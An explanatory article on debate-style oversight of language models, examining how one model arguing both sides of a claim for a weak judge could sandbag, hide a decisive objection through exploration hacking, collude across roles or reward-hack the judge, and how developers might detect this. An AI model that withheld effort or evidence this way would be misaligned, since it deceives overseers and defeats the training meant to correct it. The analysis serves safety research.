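# When one AI model argues both sides and argues one of them weakly on purpose

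## What the check tests, and why one model is asked to argue both sides

Developers of large language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. The model produces many outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A program can score the answer to a sum or a chess puzzle, but no such program exists for a research summary or a safety review, so a judge, either a person or another language model, reads the policy's output and gives a verdict that sets the reward. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are people and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)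 when they are models.

The judge is usually weaker than the policy. When a developer trains its most capable model so far, it has no stronger model to supervise it, and human experts are slow, expensive and sometimes lack the knowledge to judge an output. A weak judge cannot always tell a true claim from a well-argued false one, and it will reward both. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

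Reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward signal, happens in practice, and fairly quickly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They kept the answer key out of training and used it only to measure correctness. When the judge saw only the policy's solution, reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had learned tricks such as inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its outputs by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Mathematics has answer keys, but in a domain without them, a developer looking at a run like this would see only the rising reward.

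### The matched-strength opposition check

One remedy is to let the judge hear the other side. A persuasive argument for a false claim should contain a flaw, and an able opponent can point it out to the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their whole proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they add that only experiment can settle whether this is true in a given setting. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* applies the idea to reward hacking, where a static grader is open to exploitation and a second strong AI acting as an adversary may offer some defence.

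An argument passes the test that follows from this idea only if it still persuades the judge against an equally strong argument for the other side. "Matched-strength opposition check" is a descriptive label for this test, not an established name.

Write a for an argument that some claim is true, b for an argument that it is false, and r(a, b) for the probability the judge gives to the claim after reading both. Fix a threshold t. Then a passes if

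r(a, b) > t.

When the judge is a language model, a developer can estimate r by asking it repeatedly. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per exchange and used the share of votes for the solution as its score, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75.

The words "equally strong" appear nowhere in that inequality. They are a condition on where b came from, and it is easy to lose sight of. Let B be the set of all replies that a writer as able as the author of a could produce. What a developer would like to know is whether a survives the most damaging of them:

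min over b in B of r(a, b) > t.

Nobody can search all of B, so in practice the developer tests a against one reply, or a few. Any single reply gives a score at least as high as the minimum. A failure is therefore informative, leaving aside noise in the judge's votes, because a would do no better against the most damaging reply. A pass is much less informative, because it shows only that this particular reply did not defeat a, and the value of that evidence depends on how hard the model tried to defeat a.

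Suppose a policy argues that a software change is safe to release, and the threshold for passing is 0.7. If the reply is strong and names a specific input that crashes the program, the judge gives the claim 0.55 and it fails. If the reply is weak and is about variable names and some missing comments, the judge gives the claim 0.85 and it passes. The argument for release is identical in both cases, and the developer sees only the exchange that took place.

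The check can also fail true claims, because a strong reply may win by exploiting the judge instead of exposing a flaw. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained won on almost all prompts because it wrote at length and the judge favoured length. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a reason to worry more about the false passes that weak replies produce, at least when the verdict feeds back into training. Rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, but endorsing a bad one teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

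### Why the same model writes both arguments

The opposing argument needs to give the judge information it lacks. Elasky and colleagues compared judging with and without a critic on programming and logic tasks, using five pairings of a stronger model as critic with a weaker one as judge. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in the three pairings where it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, where critic and judge were about equally good at this, the critic made no measurable difference, and the judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic's argument. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings is a small number, but the result counts against giving the opposing side to a small model just because it is cheap.

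The obvious opponent for the policy is the policy itself. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot refute, and that using the same weights for both achieves this with little effort. The two stay matched as the policy improves, and there is no second model to train. Kenton and colleagues estimate that separate weights would double the memory their training needs, although they also suspect that sharing weights may make the two roles interfere with each other's learning.

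The argument so far concerns ability, but the check also needs equal effort, which shared weights do not guarantee. Weights determine what a model can write, but its actual output also depends on the prompt, on what earlier training rewarded, and perhaps on what the model is trying to bring about. The favoured side is the claim that the policy prefers or gains from, and the opposing side is the claim against it. A problem arises when the policy writes the better argument for the favoured side because it tries harder there.

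Instructions can only partly prevent a model from arguing weakly. The debater's prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is about as firm as such prompts get. It makes winning the primary objective and forbids the debater from conceding or abandoning its assigned statement before the end. But a debater could still make a dull, irrelevant case without conceding anything. Kenton and colleagues saw something like this when they deliberately prompted their critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Early in training, the critic was vague, quibbled over the wording of the problem, and often missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly flawed mathematics, even though nobody had reduced its abilities. Even without such a prompt, one model may not argue both sides equally persuasively. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models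 are more persuasive when they argue in line with their own beliefs, although a gap in persuasiveness is not in itself evidence of a gap in effort.

### Debate, consultancy and double consultancy

No standard training method consists of exactly this check, but several come close, and most of the relevant evidence comes from them.

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The training method is self-play, in which one model plays every role. The same method produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. Kenton and colleagues trained a shorter version, in which one policy writes a solution as "Alice" and then, under a different prompt, writes a critique of it as "Bob". The frozen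 judge reads both. If Alice's reward is r, Bob's is 1 − r. Each training batch contains examples of both roles, and both update the same weights.

Debate designs differ over who picks the sides. The 2018 proposal lets debaters defend any answer, even the same one, so that no one has to lie. Michael and colleagues assign the sides, one of them false. Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree after reading the proposed answer. A critic that is free to agree can withhold effort by agreeing with a bad claim, which at least leaves a clear record of its verdict. A model assigned to argue against the claim has to write something, so it would withhold effort by arguing weakly, which is harder to detect.

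In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the adviser the wrong answer exactly half the time, which makes it a deliberate worst case of ordinary RLHF. Their advisers and debaters were people, mostly university debaters, who could read a story that the judges could not. Judges reached the right answer 74% of the time with a consultant and 84% with a debate. The judge's prompt in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) warns that the consultant may be arguing for the incorrect answer, but this warning does not supply the missing counterargument. In an online exchange, Akbir Khan said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one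 of them might accept it. On his account, debate helps because the judge has to compare the two arguments and choose between them.

In double consultancy, the judge compares a case for each side, as in debate, but neither case responds to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They had one model argue for each answer separately, then showed the judge both sets of speeches together. (They also tried an "ensembled" form, in which the judge scores each side alone and the two scores are averaged.) The judge was 75% accurate with double consultancy and 77% accurate with full debate. This setup is close to the simplest form of the check, in which one model argues both sides and one judge reads both cases. But they trained the model to win each single consultancy on its own, so the reward gave it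 no reason to argue either side badly. A developer who changes the reward cannot assume the same result.

### Three causes of a weak opposing argument

Suppose the policy writes both arguments, the favoured side passes comfortably, and the opposing argument looks weak. This has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

The opposing argument may be weak because the opposing side is false. When there is little to say against a true claim, even an honest, hard-working opponent will produce a poor case, and the check is working as intended. *Open consultancy*, a post on letting untrusted AIs choose which answer to defend, presents a toy model in which the incorrect answer is harder to argue for on average, but how convincing either argument turns out also varies a lot at random. Because of that variation, the false side will sometimes get the better argument,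 so one weak reply is modest evidence that a claim is true.

Alternatively, the reward may encourage weak replies. If a developer rewards the policy whenever its claim passes but doesn't separately reward the quality of the reply, training makes feeble replies more common, because the policy also writes the reply and a feeble one helps its claim pass. This can happen even if the model has no plan and doesn't understand the check. Irving and colleagues described a version of this danger in 2018, when they considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly. They warned that, since nobody can define honesty in advance, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are both lies.

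The remaining explanation is that the model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, for a goal of its own. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes hiding an ability the model already has from deliberately failing to acquire one it could have learned. Either could weaken an opposing argument, but the first is the more direct threat here, because a model that knows the flaw in its own claim can simply leave it out. Training may not remove this habit, even though better replies should earn more, because debate training learns from arguments the model itself generates and cannot reinforce a criticism that never appears. Strategically choosing what to try during training is called exploration hacking, and *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking* names debaters and critics that put very low probability on useful critiques as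 an important case. Brown, Kirch and colleagues list features of debate that may make it especially prone to exploration hacking: weak judges, rewards that nobody can verify, rewards that arrive only at the end of a long exchange, and opportunities to collude.

A model may argue weakly for a claim it believes is false because its training discouraged it from saying false things. This is not sandbagging, though it can do the same damage to the check.

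The judge cannot tell these cases apart from the arguments alone, because any of them could produce the same thin reply. The model's private reasoning might help distinguish them. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) uses a second model to read that reasoning for signs of withheld effort or feigned ignorance. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, however, neither the judge nor the other debater sees it. Another test is to ask a different writer of similar ability for the opposing argument. If that writer finds the input that crashes the program, and the score drops from 0.85 to 0.55, then a stronger reply was available. This would not show whether the reward or the model's own goal was responsible for the weak one, so the next step is to change the reward. If the old reward caused the weakness, it should fade as training continues under the new one, whereas a model with its own goal would still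 have a reason to hold back.

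## Which reward rules pay a model to argue one side weakly

A developer who has one policy write both arguments must choose how to reward each. The developer could give both arguments a reward of r, the probability that the judge assigns to the claim. The developer could also reward only the supporting argument and leave the opposing one out of training, or give the supporting argument r and the opposing one 1 − r.

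In the earlier software release example, the pass mark is 0.7. The judge's score is 0.55 after the strong reply, about the crash, and 0.85 after the weak one, about variable names.

| Reward rule | Strong reply earns | Weak reply earns | Direct effect of training on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments earn r | 0.55 | 0.85 | Weaker |
| Opposing argument earns nothing | 0 | 0 | None |
| Zero-sum: r and 1 − r | 0.45 | 0.15 | Stronger |

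The last column follows from how reinforcement learning uses a reward. The basic policy-gradient method samples some text and subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, from the reward the text received. It then makes the text more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The quality of the replies therefore depends on which reward the algorithm assigns to the replies' own words.

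### Both arguments earn r

Few developers would choose this rule on purpose, but it is easy to adopt by accident. Suppose the prompt asks for the case for release and then the strongest case against it in one response, and the developer rewards the response when the release claim does well. The algorithm gives the words of both cases the same credit, and that credit is 0.30 higher when the model writes a weak case against release instead of a strong one.

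If the policy starts out writing both kinds of reply equally often, the average reward is 0.70. The weak reply scores 0.15 above average and the strong one 0.15 below, so ordinary training to increase reward is enough to make weak replies steadily more common. A reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure would strengthen the incentive, because the weak reply would then receive the full 1.

In the notation of the check, training moves toward

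max over a and b of r(a, b),

although the check depends on the minimum over b. The opposing argument becomes a second argument for release. The case for release also comes under less pressure to be good, since a sloppy one will do well against a reply about variable names. A developer who notices replies that concede outright can penalise them, but irrelevant objections would still pay.

### The opposing argument earns nothing

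If the developer leaves the reply's text out of the update, training does not directly reinforce or discourage the reply. The reply then depends on the prompt and what the policy already tends to write, so a policy that already favors one side can keep arguing the other side badly without being penalized.

The rule is not entirely neutral. The two roles share weights, so practice at arguing for claims will change how the policy argues against them, in a direction that is hard to predict. The supporting argument also keeps improving against a reply that isn't being trained, so the two may stop being equally strong. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debate runs with a frozen critic did about as well as training with no critic, or worse. Their frozen critic was a model accessed through an API, so this is only indirect evidence about a policy that replies to itself.

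A policy that reasons about its reward might also infer that a weak reply adds 0.30 to the reward for its own earlier argument. Training would neither reinforce nor discourage the reply because of this increase.

### Zero-sum rewards, and who gets the credit

With r for the supporting argument and 1 − r for the opposing one, a weak reply cuts the opposing role's reward from 0.45 to 0.15. Training pushes the reply toward the lowest r it can reach, and pushes the case for release toward whatever holds up best against such replies:

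max over a of min over b of r(a, b).

The check depends on the inner minimum. Irving and colleagues put the same idea in terms of complexity theory. A judge who hears a single argument x can settle questions of the form "is there an x that convinces me?" With an opponent, the question becomes "is there an x that convinces me whatever y the opponent replies with?", and computer scientists believe this form covers a strictly larger class of problems.

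The two rewards add up to 1 whether the reply is strong (0.55 + 0.45) or weak (0.85 + 0.15). If a developer credits the whole exchange with their sum, every exchange gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing about arguing well. A zero-sum reward works only if the algorithm credits each role's text with that role's own reward.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, give a formula for doing this when one model plays both sides of a game. Applied to the check, the update is the average over many exchanges of

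r · ∇ log π(a) + (1 − r) · ∇ log π(b | a).

Here π is the policy and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of the text a. The term for the reply b is multiplied by 1 − r, so the update raises the probability of replies more when they lower r.

Pooling rewards can also go wrong more subtly. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve small zero-sum games presented as payoff tables. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each output against the average of a group of outputs. They prove that if a single output counts as both players' move and both rewards enter the same group, the two rewards' contributions to the weight update cancel exactly in every batch.

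The same cancellation happens with r and 1 − r. The group average is always 0.5, so one push is proportional to r − 0.5 and the other to 0.5 − r, and both act on the same text. The rewards would cancel this way if a developer requested both arguments in one response and applied both rewards to all of it. Nie and colleagues say their result applies only to this merged arrangement and not, for example, to separate copies of the policy.

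Each role also needs its own baseline. If strong and weak replies are equally common, the supporting role averages 0.70 and the opposing role 0.30. Measured against the opposing role's average, a strong opposing reply scores +0.15 and a weak one −0.15. With a single baseline of 0.50 for both roles, those scores become −0.05 and −0.35, so the algorithm makes even the strong reply that found the crash less likely.

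*Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which also trains one model to play both sides, warns that a single baseline biases the gradients. Strictly, a fixed baseline adds noise to the policy-gradient update without changing its average, but the noise can be enough to ruin a run. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, their models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty thinking traces. This finding concerns the training method and isn't evidence about judges, because the rules decided the winner in their games (noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a simple negotiation).

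Kenton and colleagues assign credit to each role through their sampling method. For each problem, they pick one turn at random and generate the earlier turns once. They then sample several responses at the chosen turn, have the judge score each resulting exchange, and update the policy only on the text of that turn. When the chosen turn is the critique, the algorithm compares several replies to the same solution. In the software example, it would compare the reply about the crash, which scored 0.45, with the reply about variable names, which scored 0.15, both made against the same case for release.

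### Where the favoured side comes from

When both arguments earn r, the reward makes the model favour the claim whose probability the developer rewards. A simple test is to reverse the claim, so that r measures the probability that the change is unsafe, and train again under the same rule. The weak argument should now be the one for release.

If the opposing argument earns nothing, or earns 1 − r, a persistent preference for one side has to come from somewhere else. One source is the policy's own proposed answer. In the training by Kenton and colleagues, the policy writes a solution and then has to attack it, and it may be bad at finding its own mistakes. That would be a lack of ability rather than effort, but it would harm the check in the same way.

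The model's prior belief is another source, although it is hard to measure. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the prompt asks one model to choose a stance and assigns its opponent the other. In some conditions the model reads a description of the judge before choosing, so its choice may partly reflect what that judge would accept.

A model's trained values can also weaken one side, for example if earlier training taught it not to argue for anything harmful. Or the model may have a goal of its own, such as getting the software released. *Exploration Hacking* includes a grading prompt for judging whether a model underperforms because it objects to the content or because it wants to avoid a change to its weights. The prompt's test is whether the model would behave the same way if nothing suggested that it was in training.

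A pure reward-seeker, meaning a policy that only wants the reward for the role it is playing, has no favoured side under zero-sum rewards with randomly assigned sides. Before the assignment, it expects

½ · r + ½ · (1 − r) = ½,

whatever the judge tends to think of the claim, so it gains nothing from making the judge friendlier to releases in general. After the assignment, it gains by arguing its own side as well as it can. A weak opposing argument from such a policy would have to come from a lack of ability, from incomplete training, or from there being little to say.

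### How far the theory supports zero-sum rewards

It helps to stop rewarding a model for arguing weakly, and doing so requires little beyond careful bookkeeping. It is less clear whether this also makes true claims win. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a zero-sum game and call a debate truth promoting if optimal play produces only correct answers. They note that this is easy to achieve for a system of equations, where anyone can check the solution. On a question such as which immigration policy is better, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

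Debate has a proven guarantee in a simplified game where the world is a list of features and each debater reveals one feature per turn, for N turns each. If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth promoting, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature whatever the other does. The guarantee no longer holds if the answer depends on more than N features. The game leaves out false statements about features, on the grounds that an opponent would expose them and the judge would penalise them.

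Both steps assume a debater who wants to win. Suppose the relevant features of the software change are its test results, one of which is the crash. The debater arguing for release omits the crash, and only the opposing debater has a reason to mention it. If the opposing debater withholds it too, nobody reveals it. Similarly, a false statement about a test result is a losing move only if somebody challenges it.

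Weak opposition can return even when nothing rewards it. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they have none to practise on. One debater could then go back to lying and win for a while. The researchers suggest keeping a pool of opponents from different stages of training, though they say this is not guaranteed to work.

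### A policy can accept the loss

A policy that has a goal besides reward is the more direct threat. In the opposing role, giving the weak reply lowers its reward by 0.30. If the release counts for more than 0.30 units of reward under the policy's goals, it does better by arguing weakly.

Arguing one side weakly may lose a policy less than 0.30 in reward. If the policy counts the rewards of both roles as its own, a weak reply loses it 0.30 on the reply and gains it 0.30 on the case for release. Its total is 1 either way, so even a slight preference for the verdict could be enough to make it argue weakly. Per-role credit does not change this calculation, because it only updates the weights afterwards, making strong replies more likely once the policy has written some. A policy that aims to keep its present weights therefore has a reason never to write strong replies. Whether this habit could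 last despite the reward lost on the replies depends on the details of training.

Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, so that the model becomes "one agent competing against itself". They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would help a debater find a flaw in the other side's argument, but it would not stop a debater that has already found the flaw from leaving it out.

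In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a research agent is safe because debate training has made it mostly honest. The argument holds only if the model does not deliberately underperform during training. They describe one possible failure, in which a debater avoids good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them, and write that they do not yet know how to rule this out.

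One of their early ideas is a test in which the developer trains the critic further while holding the other debater fixed. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, they count that as evidence that that debater was not holding back. The same test could be used on a suspect critic, where a large fall would show that the critic had stronger replies available all along. A small fall would be less reassuring, since a critic that deliberately withholds its best replies could keep doing so during the extra training.

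### Rewarding arguments for false claims

A different objection applies even when the policy argues both sides as well as it can. If the release is safe, the opposing role gets more reward the better it convinces the judge that the release is unsafe. Irving and colleagues concede that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive.

The rewards that Kenton and colleagues used gave a critic an incentive to quibble with a correct solution rather than concede. If all eight of the judge's votes would go to a correct solution, a critic that concedes gets a reward of 0, while one whose quibble wins over a single vote gets 0.125. Their default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training the critic rarely conceded. It behaved much the same under a second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. That prompt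 let a critic that found no error respond honestly by pointing the judge to the step most worth checking, without calling the solution right or wrong.

Irving and colleagues answer the objection by letting debaters choose their sides, so the rules reward nobody for fooling the judge. They hope that both debaters will then compete to tell the truth most convincingly. In their own experiment, they did assign one player to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, debaters who are free to choose should end up honest. The two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. A search algorithm picked the players' pixels, so the experiment did not train any model to lie.

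Free choice is a good answer for debate in general, but in this check it can leave no one arguing against the claim. Both debaters run on the same weights and are likely to have the same beliefs, so their agreement adds little evidence that the claim is true. The incentives can also favour agreement when the judge needs to hear an objection. Kovařík and Carey show that if the rules treat both debaters alike, the game is symmetric, so two debaters with the same answer can each expect to win half the time. In the software example, a debater that argues against release and names the crash earns only 0.45, so it does better to agree and expect 0.50. The judge then never hears about the crash, which would have brought the claim below the 0.7 threshold. More generally, a debater that can choose freely gains by dissenting only if r would fall below 0.5, but the developer wants to hear every objection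 that would bring r down to 0.7.

A compromise is to let one debater choose its side and assign the other side to its opponent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested this under the name "open debate". The opponent helped when the first debater chose the wrong answer, since a weak judge was then much more accurate than when a lone consultant made the same mistake. But the first debater chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions involving images, which left the opponent to defend a wrong answer. If a developer trained a model on such debates with zero-sum rewards, the model would mostly practice arguing for wrong answers when it played the opponent.

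## How deliberate weak arguing could survive reinforcement learning

Under zero-sum rewards, the reply about the crash earns 0.45 and the reply about variable names earns only 0.15. Training should find the better reply and make it common, so it is puzzling that a policy could keep arguing weakly.

Deliberate weak arguing could survive reinforcement learning because debate training can only reinforce text that the policy itself has written. A reward of 0.45 for mentioning the crash has no effect on a policy that never mentions it.

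Redwood Research gives the example of a model that discovers an unknown vulnerability in Linux while reading the source code during its initial training. The developer later rewards it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model wants to save the vulnerability for its own use, it can simply never exploit it, and training will not bring it out. This is easy because the model already knows which action would earn more reward, and that action is so unlike the others that random sampling won't produce it. The same is true of a model that has noticed a specific input that crashes a program, since it knows that reporting the crash would earn more reward and it won't name that input by chance while criticizing variable names.

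Vaguer objections are harder to suppress. Suppose the policy sometimes writes that the program may mishandle unusual inputs. If the judge scores that reply slightly higher, training makes it more common, and the policy then needs only a small further change to name the input that causes the crash. To keep hiding the crash deliberately, the policy may therefore have to avoid vague objections like this one too.

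### What counts as exploration hacking

The formal definition in *Exploration Hacking* has two conditions and starts from the policies the developer hopes training will reach, along with the outputs those policies would produce with high probability. When the model argues the opposing side, these outputs are replies that raise the most damaging objection available.

The first condition is systematic under-sampling. On a non-negligible share of the training prompts, the policy is extremely unlikely to produce the desired outputs, so the algorithm gets almost no signal to move toward them. The second is latent capability, meaning the policy could produce those outputs. Evidence for this would be that a similar prompt elicits them, or that a policy with slightly different weights produces them. The paper offers both as possible heuristics and invites improvements.

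A developer can easily look for the first kind by asking the same model, outside the debate, to list inputs that might crash the program. If the crash appears on that list but almost never in the opposing arguments, both conditions hold. If it doesn't appear, the developer learns less, because a policy that acts to get the software released has the same incentive to omit the crash from a code review.

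Neither condition includes a motive, although the paper's informal definition requires the policy to alter its exploration strategically. A policy could meet both conditions just because earlier training made it reluctant to criticise its developer's software.

### Why no update happens

GRPO, the algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt, shows the mechanism clearly. It gives output i the advantage

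A(i) = (R(i) − μ) / (σ + ε),

where R(i) is the output's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the case for release, all weak, and each earns a reward of 0.15. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy. The only term left in the update is usually a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the model as it was before this training began. If that model already argued weakly, the penalty helps preserve the behavior.

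If one of the eight replies names the crash, the mean becomes 0.1875, the strong reply gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each weak reply gets about −0.38. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the strong reply would get almost the same advantage if it earned only 0.03 more than the others instead of 0.30. Increasing the reward for strong arguments therefore has little effect here, and how often the policy writes one matters much more.

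If the policy writes a strong reply with probability p, the share of groups containing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^8.

The chance of a useful group is 57% when p is 0.1, but only 0.8% when p is 0.001. A run of 1,000 groups would therefore contain about 570 useful groups at the higher probability and about eight at the lower. Eight could still be enough to start a recovery, since each success makes the next more likely. If p is one in a million, the first useful group would appear after about 125,000 groups on average. For the habit to last through a long run, the policy must break it in far fewer than one in a thousand replies.

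Real judges are noisy, so the rewards in a group seldom tie. With eight votes per exchange, two equally weak replies might earn 0.125 and 0.25. GRPO then updates the policy, but it can only favour one weak reply over another. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a chance difference of one vote can produce a full-sized update.

Developers can encourage variety by sampling less predictable words or by adding a bonus for unusual outputs. This may help, but varied arguments can still all be weak, such as eight different complaints about coding style. *Exploration Hacking* suggests that GRPO might be easier to defeat than PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a separately trained prediction, because GRPO's baseline falls when every output in a group is weak. The paper tested only GRPO, and PPO also depends on the policy sampling something better.

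### Holding back only the decisive objection

In complete under-exploration, the model avoids all high-reward replies. Its reward in the opposing role stays near 0.15, and the developer may conclude that the model cannot learn to criticise software. But a flat reward curve is also a reason to investigate, particularly if the model writes good code reviews elsewhere.

Partial under-exploration is harder to notice because the policy argues competently and wins some debates, but never raises the decisive objection. Suppose it learns to point out that one module has no tests, and the judge lowers the probability that the release is safe to 0.72. The opposing role's reward rises to 0.28, almost twice what it was before, so training appears to be working. But neither side has mentioned the crash, and the claim still clears the 0.7 threshold.

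The developer needs to know how much reward the policy could have earned, but the reward curve shows only what it did earn. Averaging makes the difference harder to see. If the policy holds back on 2% of claims and loses 0.17 each time, its average reward falls by only about 0.003. Under zero-sum rewards, the opposing role's curve also depends on how well the supporting role argues, so both curves may stay flat when the two roles improve together, even if neither is holding back.

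*Exploration Hacking* divides partial under-exploration into two forms by the policy's goal. In the instrumental form, the policy settles for a reward well below the highest it could reach, for example to keep an ability below a threshold that would worry the developer. In the terminal form, the policy tries to preserve or reinforce a behaviour it prefers, and its reward may be close to the maximum.

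A weak judge makes the terminal form possible in debate. If the judge finds an invented licensing problem as convincing as the crash, the policy can argue about the licence instead and still earn 0.45. The release fails the check, the developer sorts out the licence, and the crash remains in the program. The paper acknowledges a dispute over whether the terminal form should count as exploration hacking, since the policy may fully satisfy the reward function.

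### Five stages at which correction can fail

Exploration is only one part of how training removes a behaviour. Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe five stages, each dependent on the one before: opportunity, failed execution, reward change, update and generalisation. If any stage fails, this direct form of correction stops.

Opportunity means that training includes prompts on which the policy would argue weakly. If the policy argues weakly only on claims about code it wrote itself, and the developer trains it only on competition mathematics, it never argues weakly during training.

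The policy must then sometimes fail to carry out the habit, for example by naming the crash by mistake or by holding back so clumsily that the judge notices. A policy that always attacks the documentation is less likely to slip, because it doesn't need to understand the software. A policy that picks a plausible objection other than the crash has to keep the crash in mind, which makes the crash easier to reveal accidentally.

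A slip must also change the reward. A judge that doesn't understand why the crash matters will not reward a reply for naming it. Even with a better judge, coarse rewards can fail to distinguish strong replies from weak ones. Suppose the judge casts one vote for or against release instead of eight, and votes against it 45% of the time after the strong reply and 15% of the time after the weak one. The strong reply then earns more than a given weak reply only about 38% of the time, and the two tie more than half the time.

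Next, the algorithm must convert the difference in reward into a useful update. In a long debate with one reward at the end, the sentence about the crash may get the same credit as the padding around it. Many algorithms also limit how much a single batch can change the policy, so a rare success takes effect more slowly.

The last stage is generalisation. A policy that learns to disclose this crash may still withhold flaws in other releases. Brown and colleagues attribute the persistence of sandbagging in their debate experiments mainly to a failure to generalise, even though the debaters often made mistakes that lost them reward.

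Training can also remove a behaviour indirectly. Practice at opposing thousands of neutral claims might make the policy a more forthright critic in general, including on claims where it used to hold back. Brown and colleagues leave out this indirect effect because it is harder to analyse, so a break in their chain means the behaviour could persist but is not certain to. They also warn that when a judge penalises clumsy sandbagging, training may produce subtler sandbagging instead of less of it. A fall in the number of obviously feeble replies could therefore result from less sandbagging or from better-hidden sandbagging.

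### Sandbagging, exploration hacking, reward hacking and collusion

More than one of these terms can apply to the same weak reply. They differ in what the policy is doing and how that affects the reward.

| Behaviour | What defines it | Usual effect on the policy's reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Deliberately performing below ability | Lower | The policy knows about the crash but complains about variable names |
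| Exploration hacking | Choosing what to try so as to influence what training produces | Lower, though not always | The policy never names crashes, so training cannot reinforce naming them |
| Reward hacking | Earning reward in a way the developer did not intend | Higher | The policy wins the judge over with a spurious objection |
| Collusion | Two roles cooperating when they should compete | One role gains what the other loses | The case for release omits the crash and the reply doesn't mention it |

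Reward hacking does not require intention. If both arguments earn r, a weak opposing argument is reward hacking because it earns more reward. Under zero-sum rewards, the same argument lowers the opposing role's reward by 0.30, so a policy that writes it deliberately is sandbagging. It is also exploration hacking if the policy is trying to affect its own training.

Collusion is easier to arrange when both roles share the same weights, because they are likely to have similar goals and each can guess what the other will do without communicating. In the simplest form of the check, they hardly need to coordinate, since the supporting role can argue its best and only the opposing role has to hold back. But Brown and colleagues point out that zero-sum rewards also give each role a reason to defect, and make any slip in the collusion produce a clear difference in reward. They expect the outcome to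 depend heavily on whether slips occur, unless a failure of generalisation protects the collusion.

### Why a debate-based safety case depends on exploration

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a research agent, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is safe to use in a particular setting. Their case depends on debate training reaching an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with a different policy. They argue that a system in that state gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.

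If further training brings little improvement, that doesn't show that the debaters have found their best strategies. If the opposing debater never mentions the crash, the supporting debater does best by leaving it out too, and both may stop improving at that point. Training will then have taught the supporting debater to omit the crash, and the argument that equilibrium produces correct answers does not apply.

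Buhl and colleagues therefore require what they call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards by leaving some strategies untried. They call the lack of a reliable way to get this evidence a major gap. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium, but describe this view as "mostly a hunch."

With an exploration guarantee, the developer would need to know only whether the model could get substantially more reward, and would not have to define scheming or find out what the model wants. However, the guarantee is useful only if the judge rewards the right things, because otherwise better exploration may lead the model to better ways of fooling the judge.

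Another of their early ideas is to sample a trusted model several times and use its best result to estimate how much a policy should be able to find. Suppose a weaker, trusted model mentions the crash in one reply out of ten. At least one of eight replies will mention it 57% of the time, so a stronger policy that never does is probably withholding it or has a surprising gap in its abilities. This test would miss an objection that only the stronger policy can find.

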